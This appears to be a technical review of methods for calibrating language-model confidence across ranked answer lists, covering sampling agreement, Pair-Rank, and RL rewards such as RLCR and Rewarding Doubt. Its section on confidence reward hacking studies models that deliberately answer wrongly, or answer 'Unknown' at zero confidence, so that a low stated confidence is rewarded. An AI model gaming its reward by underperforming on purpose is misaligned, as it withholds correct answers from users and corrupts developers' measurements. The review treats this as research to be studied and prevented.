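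Rewarding a model for correct answers favours narrower samples. Suppose three answers have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of being right. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 38% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$), while one that always gives the first is right 50% of the time. If training continued until the model always gave the first answer, the sampled gap between the first two would be 100 percentage points, although the first would still be only 20 points more likely to be right. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that counteracts this by favouring agreement among correct answers and disagreement among incorrect ones.

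Müller and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about models with further training. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models, with ten runs per prompt. Of four methods, only agreement between runs was well calibrated. Two of the others, which were not, were the confidence that models stated in words and the probability of the word "True" when a model judged its own answer.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately, ten times, so their figures are shares of verdicts and need not add up to 100% across the options. One of their main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if every confidence figure is too high. It is reasonable to expect agreement to be informative in current models, but risky to treat a 70% share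 as a 70% chance of being right without checking it on questions with known answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments checked only the most common answer, so they don't establish that the second answer's share is accurate, and the gap depends on both.

### When a model repeats its mistakes

Agreement is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Althoubi tested whether they do by taking eight samples per problem from two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The measure is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a model gives four wrong answers and three of them match, three of the six possible pairs are identical, so the chance is 0.5.

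Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems). For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, which has mathematics problems with open answers, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions with four options. The increase remained in all nine comparisons limited to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. This restriction was needed because models make fewer mistakes when they reason, so the two modes were wrong on different problems, which could have explained the increase.

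An estimated gap can make a model's error look like a confident answer. If six of eight runs give the same wrong diagnosis and two give the right one, the sampled gap is 50 points in favor of the wrong diagnosis. More sampling will make that estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

Still, agreement was the best single signal that Althoubi tested. On the four problem sets not used for fitting, its AUROC for the smaller model was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without. Althoubi also tried to correct mistakes by giving more weight to samples with higher confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set did significantly better than a plain majority vote.

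### Combining many ranked lists

A developer can also ask for the whole ranked list many times and look at how often the order changes. Turning those changes into probabilities requires an assumption about how the model writes a list. The Plackett–Luce model, a standard choice in statistics, treats a list as a series of draws without replacement. The model draws its first answer according to the answer distribution, removes it, draws the next from what remains, and so on. The probability of the list 1, 2, 3, … is

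$$p_1 \times \frac{p_2}{1-p_1} \times \frac{p_3}{1-p_1-p_2} \times \cdots$$

Under this assumption, the chance that answer A comes before answer B depends only on their own probabilities:

$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

If A precedes B in 75 of 100 lists, the estimated odds are 3 to 1 in favor of A, but because of sampling error the true odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 1 to 5 to 1. The odds also don't determine the gap between their probabilities, because 60% and 20% have the same ratio as 30% and 10%. Calculating the gap requires comparing all the answers and making their probabilities add up to 1, which again assumes that no correct answer is missing.

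Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, built a method called Pair-Rank on this assumption. They suspected that a model's ranking of two answers might be more accurate than the confidences it states, which mostly fell between 80% and 100%. Pair-Rank collects several lists for a question and searches for the probabilities that make the observed orders most likely, by minimizing

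$$-\sum_{A,B} n_{AB} \log \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

where $n_{AB}$ is the number of lists with A ahead of B. They tried it on GPT-4, with five lists per question and six sets of questions.

| Method | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs | 0.120 | 0.669 |
| Pair-Rank | 0.069 | 0.676 |

Pair-Rank was better calibrated on four of the six sets, with an ECE as low as 0.028 on sports questions, but it was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. These figures cover only the confidence in the final answer, and the study did not test the gaps.

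Pair-Rank's weak point is its assumption that the model draws its answers at random, as in Plackett–Luce. Under that assumption, a model with the flat distribution would write its answers in the correct order in only 5% of lists, and one with the peaked distribution in only 31%. But a model prompted for a ranked list is being told to sort its answers, and an MRR reward trains it to do so. If it always sorts correctly, it writes the same list every time, whichever of the two distributions it has. A then precedes B in all 100 lists, and Pair-Rank's estimate of the first answer's probability moves towards 100%, even if the true probability is 27%.

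Most models probably fall somewhere between drawing and sorting. Suppose a model sorts by estimates that vary from run to run, and the true gap between A and B is 20 points. If the estimated gap has a standard deviation of 30 points, A comes first in about 75% of lists. If the standard deviation is 5 points, A comes first in practically all of them. A developer would therefore have to know how noisy the estimates are to work out the gap from how often A comes first. As a model gets better at ranking, its lists also vary less, so repeating them gives less information about the gap.

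### Comparing answers to different questions

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, use comparisons differently, in a method they call relative confidence estimation. The model first answers a set of multiple-choice questions. It then sees two of the questions with its answers and picks the one it is more confident it got right. The model compares each question with several others chosen at random.

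The researchers treat the questions as players in a tournament and turn the results into scores with three methods from games and statistics: Elo ratings, TrueSkill and the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry uses the same formula as Pair-Rank but applies it to questions instead of answers.

They tested five models on 14 sets of questions, using 250 questions from each. Their main measure is the model's accuracy on the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible number of questions kept. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, of the best scoring method for each model.

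| Model | Gain over stating a confidence once | Gain over combining repeated answers and stated confidences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

For Llama, the advantage of comparisons over repeated answers grew from 2.2 points with 5 comparisons per question to 4.9 with 15, while for GPT-4o it stopped growing after 10. When GPT-4o compared the difficulty of two questions without seeing its answers, its score fell from 87.2% to 81.9%. Much of the remaining performance must therefore come from recognizing hard questions, which doesn't help separate the answers within one list. Asking GPT-4o to reason about each comparison lowered its score from 87.2% to 86.8%.

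The researchers rescale the scores so that the lowest in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A question's score therefore depends on the other questions in the set and is not a probability. Recalibrating the scores on questions with known answers could turn them into probabilities.

A developer might adapt the method to ranked lists by comparing each answer on a list with reference answers to other questions. If a model picks "pulmonary embolism" over reference answers that are right 40% of the time, but not over those that are right 60% of the time, its estimated probability is roughly between 40% and 60%. Repeating this for "heart attack" would give an estimate of the gap between the two diagnoses. The reference answers would play the role of the coin flips in Savage's argument. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if the model can compare an answer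 it ranked second with its first answers to other questions.

### Questions with several correct answers

All methods based on shares have trouble when a question has more than one right answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, illustrate this with two questions about headache drugs. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model says acetaminophen in 18 of 20 runs, so agreement gives a confidence of 0.9. When asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it says acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. It is still right in 18 of 20 runs, but the confidence in acetaminophen falls to 0.3. In a ranked list, these shares would put ibuprofen 30 points ahead, even though both answers are certainly correct.

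To measure the effect, the researchers built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. They tested 15 ways of estimating confidence. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Agreement between runs | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 79.0 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 76.8 |
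| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 75.4 |

When a question has more correct answers, the model is right more often, but its repeated answers agree less often. Agreement falls more for larger models. Between questions with one correct answer and questions with six, agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by only 6 for the 8-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model can produce more of the valid answers and alternates between them.

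Their remedy, semantic confidence aggregation, adds up the token probabilities of all the sampled responses to a question, so several valid answers raise the total instead of splitting the confidence among them. Adding up the answers' shares would not distinguish one question from another, because the shares total 100% on every question. That version had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in the experiments.

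On questions with one correct answer, the new method and plain agreement had AUROCs of 0.805 and 0.802. On a mixture of all four kinds of question, these fell to 0.767 and 0.753. The new method therefore recovers a small part of the AUROC lost on the mixture. It also produces one score per question, which indicates whether the model is likely to give a valid answer. A ranked list needs a separate probability for each answer, and when several can be right, those probabilities may add up to more than 100%.

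Having the model judge each answer separately accounts for questions with several correct answers. The probability of "True" differed by less than 4 points between questions with one correct answer and those with six, while agreement among repeated answers differed by 15. But the probability of "True" was far too high throughout, and its AUROC on the mixed questions was only 0.667.

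## Rewards for a calibrated confidence in one answer

Instead of estimating a model's probabilities from its outputs, a developer can train the model to state them. The best-studied methods ask for one answer and one number, the probability that the answer is right. That number also limits the gap in a ranked list. If only one answer can be right and the first has probability $p_1$, the second can have neither more than $p_1$ nor more than $1-p_1$, so

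$$\max(0,\ 2p_1-1) \;\le\; p_1-p_2 \;\le\; p_1$$

If the first answer really has a 94% chance of being right, the gap is between 88 and 94 points. If it has a 27% chance, the gap can be anywhere from 0 to 27 points.

### Why a correct-or-not reward ignores doubt

RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right receives $p$ on average, whatever confidence it states. Saying "I don't know" also receives 0, so guessing never lowers the reward.

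Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the confidence that a model states after such training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and then prompted it for a confidence between 0 and 100. Nearly all of its confidences were between 90% and 100%, but it was right only 63.0% of the time. Its ECE was 0.37, its Brier score 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50, the same figures it would have got by always stating 100%.

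The untrained model was overconfident too. Its ECE on HotpotQA was even higher, at 0.53, because it was right only 39.7% of the time. RLVR lowered ECE there by making more answers correct. On six other sets of questions, where RLVR barely changed accuracy, it raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Rewarding Doubt: a bet on a fixed answer

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, treat confidence as a bet. (Some papers cite this work as Stangel and colleagues, after the first author of an earlier version.) The model states a confidence $q$, and its reward is the log score:

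$$R = \begin{cases}\ln q & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \ln(1-q) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The model states $q$ as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers divide by 10. Since the logarithm of 0 is infinite, they keep $q$ between 0.001 and 0.999. The table shows the bet for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. (The researchers also rescale the rewards to run from −1 to 1, which doesn't change which number is best.)

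| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 10 | −0.00 | −6.91 | −2.07 |

Raising the stated confidence from 7 to 10 adds 0.36 to the log score when the answer is right and subtracts 5.7 when it is wrong. Because the log score is a proper scoring rule, a model maximizes its expected score by reporting its actual confidence.

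With eleven levels, an honest number only approximates the model's probability. Under this reward, 9 is the best choice for any probability between about 85% and 98%, and 3 is best between about 25% and 35%. In the two cases at the start of this report, an ideal model would give the clot a 9 in case A and a 3 in case B, and a clinician could easily tell these apart. But it would also give the heart attack a 3 in case B, which would hide the 2-percentage-point gap between the two diagnoses.

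In training, the model first writes an answer, which is then held fixed, and the reward changes only how the model chooses its confidence in that answer. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They counted an answer as right if enough of its words matched an accepted answer.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
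| Untrained model, same prompt | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Five guesses with probabilities | 0.161 | 0.667 | 60.2% |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

The probe is a small separate network that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. It was about as well calibrated as Rewarding Doubt but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Before Rewarding Doubt training, the model mostly gave a confidence of 8 or more, and afterwards it used much more of the scale. The trained model needs only a few extra tokens to state its confidence, whereas measuring agreement between answers takes ten full runs.

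The method improved calibration in four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, though less evenly. ECE fell to 0.026 for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 0.148 for Qwen2.5 3B, down from 0.533. The probe had a lower ECE than the method for all four models, but the comparison is not quite fair to either because they used different prompts and so judged different answers. Qwen2.5 3B was right 25% of the time with the probe's prompt and 42% with the other.

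Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested the trivia-trained model on questions from other fields. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE was 0.293, about the same as the untrained model's 0.282. They say this shows the limits of ECE, since the confidences did become more informative. That's true, but someone who reads the confidences as probabilities would still be misled by an average error of 29 points.

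One of their experiments comes close to a ranked list. It used QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with many correct answers. The researchers told the model to list every answer it knew, with a confidence from 0 to 10 after each, and applied the log score to each confidence separately. Only about a quarter of the answers were right, and the untrained model's ECE was 0.532. Training reduced it to 0.082 according to one of the paper's tables and 0.106 according to another, with AUROCs of 0.695 and 0.727 respectively. A model trained to give only one answer per question also did better on lists than the untrained model, with an ECE of 0.178.

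Several answers to a QAMPARI question can be right at once, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to attach useful numbers to the items in a list, but not that it can divide 100% among diagnoses when only one can be right.

### RLCR: one reward for the answer and the confidence

Rewarding Doubt leaves the answers as they are. Damani and colleagues wanted to improve the answers and the confidence together, with one reward for the whole response. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one,

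$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A right answer stated with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. At 30% confidence, the rewards are 0.51 and −0.09.

A model might be able to exploit such a reward. It could write an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0%, and have perfect calibration. Damani and colleagues prove that this never pays. The average Brier penalty is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, by the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper. Subtracting it from the average correctness reward $p$ gives

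$$E = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right, so the model should state $p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0, and any answer with some chance of being right earns more on average.

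However, RLCR gives a weaker incentive than RLVR to choose the best answer. In case B, choosing the heart attack at 25% over the clot at 27% lowers the expected reward by 0.02 under RLVR but by about 0.01 under RLCR. In general, the reduction under RLCR is $p_1^2 - p_2^2 = (p_1 - p_2)(p_1 + p_2)$. For rival answers, $p_1 + p_2$ is at most 1, and it is small when the model gives both a low probability.

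The proof extends to other scores. Let $S(q,1)$ and $S(q,0)$ be the penalties for stating $q$ when the answer is right and when it is wrong, and let $\lambda$ be the reward for a right answer. If the model is honest, its average reward is

$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0)$$

and the slope of this curve is $\lambda - S(p,1) + S(p,0)$. (The other terms cancel because a small change in an honest confidence makes no difference to the average.) The likelier answer therefore always wins only if $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ never exceeds $\lambda$. For the Brier score, this difference is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which is at most 1. For the log score it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough.

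### How the log score can favour a wrong answer

If the reward is the log score plus 1 for a correct answer, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct receives $p - H(p)$ on average, where $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$.

| Chance the answer is right | RLCR | Correctness plus log score | Log score alone |
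|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 | −0.58 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.69 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.65 |
| 94% | 0.88 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the log score, a guess with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% confidence earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer therefore earns more than any real attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. The average reward is lowest at almost exactly 27%, which happens to be the figure for the clot in case B.

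The last column is the reward that Rewarding Doubt uses. Its incentive is even worse, since an answer that is certain to be wrong earns as much as one that is certain to be right. Rewarding Doubt avoids this problem by training in two steps. The answer is already fixed when the reward applies, so training never makes an answer more likely because it was easy to judge. Accuracy on TriviaQA was the same before and after training. Damani and colleagues are right that rewards of this kind can harm accuracy, but their warning applies less to the way Bani-Harouni and colleagues used this one.

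Damani and colleagues tested both versions with the Brier score as the only reward. When the reward could change the whole response, accuracy fell to zero, and the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When it could change only the confidence and the analysis before it, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, and the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than the model would get by stating 62% every time. They suggest that their starting point, a model already trained with RLVR, may have been poor, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other.

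They also compared the Brier and log versions of the combined reward on a toy problem. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0. With the Brier score, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it almost always answered −1, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

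On HotpotQA, the log version didn't collapse. It was right 59.5% of the time, against 62.1% for the Brier version, and had an ECE of 0.07. Training doesn't necessarily produce the behaviour that the reward mathematically favours.

### Confidence reward hacking

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find the problem on ordinary questions. They call it confidence reward hacking, where a model answers wrongly on purpose so that its low confidence will be accurate.

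They describe any reward of this kind by two functions of the stated confidence $c$: $f(c)$ for right answers and $g(c)$ for wrong ones. If honesty is optimal, the slope of the honest model's average reward is $f(c) - g(c)$. Hacking can therefore raise the reward if, at any confidence, a right answer earns less than a wrong one. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, only the lowest confidences need checking. RLCR passes because both functions are 0 at $c = 0$. Correctness plus the log score fails because, at a stated confidence of 20%, it gives −0.61 for a right answer and −0.22 for a wrong one.

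The test also limits how much weight a developer can give to calibration. If the Brier penalty has weight $k$, an honest model earns $p - kp(1-p)$. At $k = 2$ this is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative for every answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. RLCR's weight of 1 is the largest safe weight. The log score is nearly safe at a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, where a deliberately wrong answer beats an honest attempt only when the attempt has less than about a 1.3% chance of being right.

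Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with each of these rewards. One of their datasets is a version of HotpotQA with two source texts removed at random from each question, which makes some questions much harder. Another, DeepMath-103K, contains difficult mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
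|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Correctness plus Brier score, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score, weight 1 (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

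With the double Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The hard questions are also the ones where a list of alternatives would be most useful. A developer might not notice these losses, because overall accuracy can still rise during training while the model stops answering the hardest questions.

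Hacking was mild in other cases. On the original HotpotQA questions, the model trained on correctness plus the log score reached 64.7%, only a point below the model trained on correctness alone. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee good training. A model trained with one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove safe, a cross between the Brier and log scores, reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems.

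Safe rewards can also push confidence in different directions. The RLCR reward penalises overstating a probability by 20 points as much as understating it by 20, while other safe rewards penalise one more than the other. All of them reward exact honesty most, but the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalised less. If a reward penalises overstatement less, first answers are likely to appear further ahead of the other answers than they are.

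### What RLCR achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model had to reason, answer, analyse what could be wrong with its answer, and state a confidence between 0 and 1. The right-hand columns show average results on six other sets of questions, from trivia to graduate-level science.

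| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR plus a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

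On questions like those it trained on, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. The RLVR model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on these questions, but those probabilities were far too high.

RLCR was also the best calibrated on the other questions, but an ECE of 0.21 is still large. Stated confidence would typically differ from actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points, which is more than many of the differences a reader cares about. Results for single datasets can also be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, all the methods were right about 90% of the time, so even the RLVR model looked well calibrated, although its stated confidence is between 85% and 100% on every question.

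Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. When the RLVR model wrote an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In mathematics, RLCR also reduced ECE, from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. For Qwen3 8B, a newer model, it reduced ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward as RLCR, written as $2q - q^2$ for right answers and $-q^2$ for wrong ones. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with a confidence above 70%, which they count as strongly overconfident, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

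In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) report weaker results for RLCR. They trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics and on programming, three times each. Compared with a correctness reward, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.199 to 0.159 in mathematics and from 0.182 to 0.075 in programming, but accuracy was 2.4 points lower in mathematics and 2.8 points lower in programming. RLCR's weaker incentive to pick the best of several unlikely answers may have contributed to the lower accuracy, though nobody has tested this.

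### Confidence in rival answers

A model trained with RLCR states one confidence per response, but different responses to the same question can contain different answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and added these averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. A model that gave three different diagnoses and stated 100% for each would have a total of 300%.

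On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar questions they were often above 100%, though closer to it than the RLVR model's totals. This is encouraging because the reward never compares one answer with another, yet the model seems to have learned that more confidence in one answer should mean less in the others.

A developer could use the same procedure to estimate the gap, for example by subtracting the average confidence in a heart attack from the average confidence in a clot. But a correct total doesn't show that the gap is right, since 60% and 40% have the same total as 95% and 5%. The total should also be below 100% whenever the sampled responses might all be wrong. And the model states a confidence only for answers it gives, so a diagnosis to which it assigns a 3% probability would usually have no stated confidence.

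The model's stated confidence usually changed little when the researchers kept an answer fixed and had the model write the analysis again. Averaging the confidence over several analyses improved calibration only modestly, so one analysis per answer may be enough.

### Penalties tied to an announced threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed a reward that needs no stated confidence at all. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the model takes a quiz with an announced threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points, and at 90% it costs 9. Answering earns on average

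$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. At a threshold of 75%, an ideal model would name the clot in case A, where it expects to earn 0.76, and decline in case B, where it would expect to lose 1.92.

The response shows only which side of the threshold the model's confidence is on. The model answers whether its confidence is 76% or 99%, and declines whether it is 74% or 5%. If it answers, and only one diagnosis can be right, the gap in confidence between the first and second diagnoses is more than $2t - 1$, or 50 points at this threshold. If it declines, the gap could be anything from 0 to 75 points.

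Damani and colleagues tested a similar reward, which gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for an error. This is the same quiz with a threshold of 50%, because subtracting 0.5 from each reward and doubling the result gives 1, 0 and −1. They then told the trained model never to decline and asked for its confidence. Accuracy was 62.1%, but ECE was 0.31, not much better than RLVR's 0.37, so learning when to decline at one threshold had taught the model little about stating a probability.

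Asking the same question at many thresholds would narrow the range. A model that answers at 60% but declines at 70% has a confidence between the two. Tan and colleagues show that combining all thresholds in this way leads back to rewards for a stated confidence. A model that states $c$ in effect enters the quiz at every threshold below $c$ and declines at every one above it. If the quiz at threshold $t$ has weight $w(t)$, the total rewards are

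$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

With $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, these come to $2c - c^2$ and $-c^2$, which is the RLCR reward. RLCR is therefore a weighted average of the threshold quiz over all thresholds, with the most weight on the low ones. This also means that the quiz discards information only because it uses a single threshold.

### Reading confidence from the output

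A model trained with any of the rewards for stated confidence has to write its confidence as a number, and Fan and colleagues found that models use only a few different numbers. In their mathematics tests, RLCR's confidences gave only 15 usable thresholds for deciding which answers to keep. Right and wrong answers often had the same confidence, so no threshold could separate them.

Their alternative, CREDO, never writes the number as text. They reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. When the model reaches the point where it would state a confidence, they read the probabilities of these tokens and calculate

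$$c = \frac{p(\text{high})}{p(\text{high}) + p(\text{low})}$$

The confidence $c$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and it is the same every time for a given response. CREDO also makes training more direct, because the training procedure can calculate how a small change in each weight would change $c$ and adjust the weights to bring $c$ closer to a target. When a model samples "0.9" as text instead, the procedure can use only the reward that number earned.

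In mathematics, CREDO had 372 usable thresholds. One CREDO run had an accuracy of 75.3%, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933, while the three RLCR runs averaged 68.2%, 0.159 and 0.831. Part of that advantage comes from a separate feature that makes the model learn more from surprising results; without it, accuracy was 72.1% and ECE was 0.122. When Fan and colleagues trained the models on programming and tested them on mathematics, CREDO's ECE was 0.117 and RLCR's was 0.170.

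They also tried a continuous readout on the finished RLCR model, by averaging over the probabilities of the digits it might have written. This improved the ranking of answers in mathematics, raising AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852, but calibration, measured by ECE, stayed about the same.

CREDO has a drawback for anyone comparing two answers to the same question. In its best-performing setting, half of the training target is whether the response was right, and the other half is the average accuracy of all eight responses to the question. This makes training less noisy, but it pulls the confidences in rival answers towards each other. Fan and colleagues prove that the best confidence under this setting is a weighted average, with about 56% of the weight on the response's own chance of being right and 44% on the model's average accuracy on the question. Suppose half of the responses say clot, with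 a 60% chance of being right, and half say heart attack, with a 20% chance. The average accuracy is 40%, so the best confidences are about 51% and 29%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 22.5, even though the average confidence is correct.

### Rewarding the order of confidences

ORCE, another method from 2026, rewards the order of confidences across responses. A reward that depends only on this order has the same limitation for confidences that MRR has for answers. Suppose one response has a 60% chance of being right and another has 20%. The model gets the same reward for stating 60% and 20%, 90% and 80%, or 51% and 50%. Such a reward can improve discrimination, but it doesn't determine how high the stated confidences should be or how far apart.

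A developer can correct the numbers afterwards with isotonic regression on questions with known answers if the order holds across all questions, but one correction can't work for every question if the order holds only among responses to the same question. Suppose the model gives two answers to each of two questions, and both times states 90% confidence in one answer and 80% in the other. The true chances are 60% and 20% on the first question, and 95% and 5% on the second. The best single correction changes 90% to 77.5% and 80% to 12.5%. The corrected numbers are then 65 points apart on both questions, although the true gaps are 40 and 90 points.

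## A probability beside every answer in the list

The most direct way to show the gaps in confidence between answers is to have the model write a probability beside each one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Just Ask for Calibration* with GPT-4 and other chatbots of the time. Their prompt asked for one, two or four guesses, from most to least likely, "and the probability that each is correct". Later papers call this method verbalized top-k.

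Psychologists had found that people become less overconfident when they first consider answers other than their own, and Tian and colleagues hoped the same would be true of models. The table shows GPT-4's ECE on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Guesses requested | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
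| 2 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for more guesses helped a lot on the two datasets where GPT-4 was overconfident and hurt slightly on the one where it was already well calibrated. Most of the benefit seems to come from GPT-4 giving lower probabilities overall, rather than from it judging better which answers are right. After temperature scaling, which corrects the general level of confidence, its Brier score on SciQ, where lower is better, was 0.165 with one guess and 0.185 with four. All these figures cover only the guess with the highest probability. The researchers didn't test whether the probabilities beside the other guesses were accurate.

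The prompt also asks about each guess separately and doesn't require the probabilities to be consistent with each other. This fault matters more for the gap than for the first answer. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, give an example from a multiple-choice question about advertising rules. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had no strong second choice, then gave option I 95% and option H 35%, although only one option could be right.

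Those two numbers can be read in at least three ways. Taken literally, they are 60 percentage points apart. Dividing each by their total of 130% gives 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. If the 95% is correct, H can have at most 5%, so the gap is at least 90 points. Totals above 100% are apparently common. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites a 2026 study by Wang and Stengel-Eskin in which the confidences of listed candidates often added up to more than that.

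### Making the model divide up 100%

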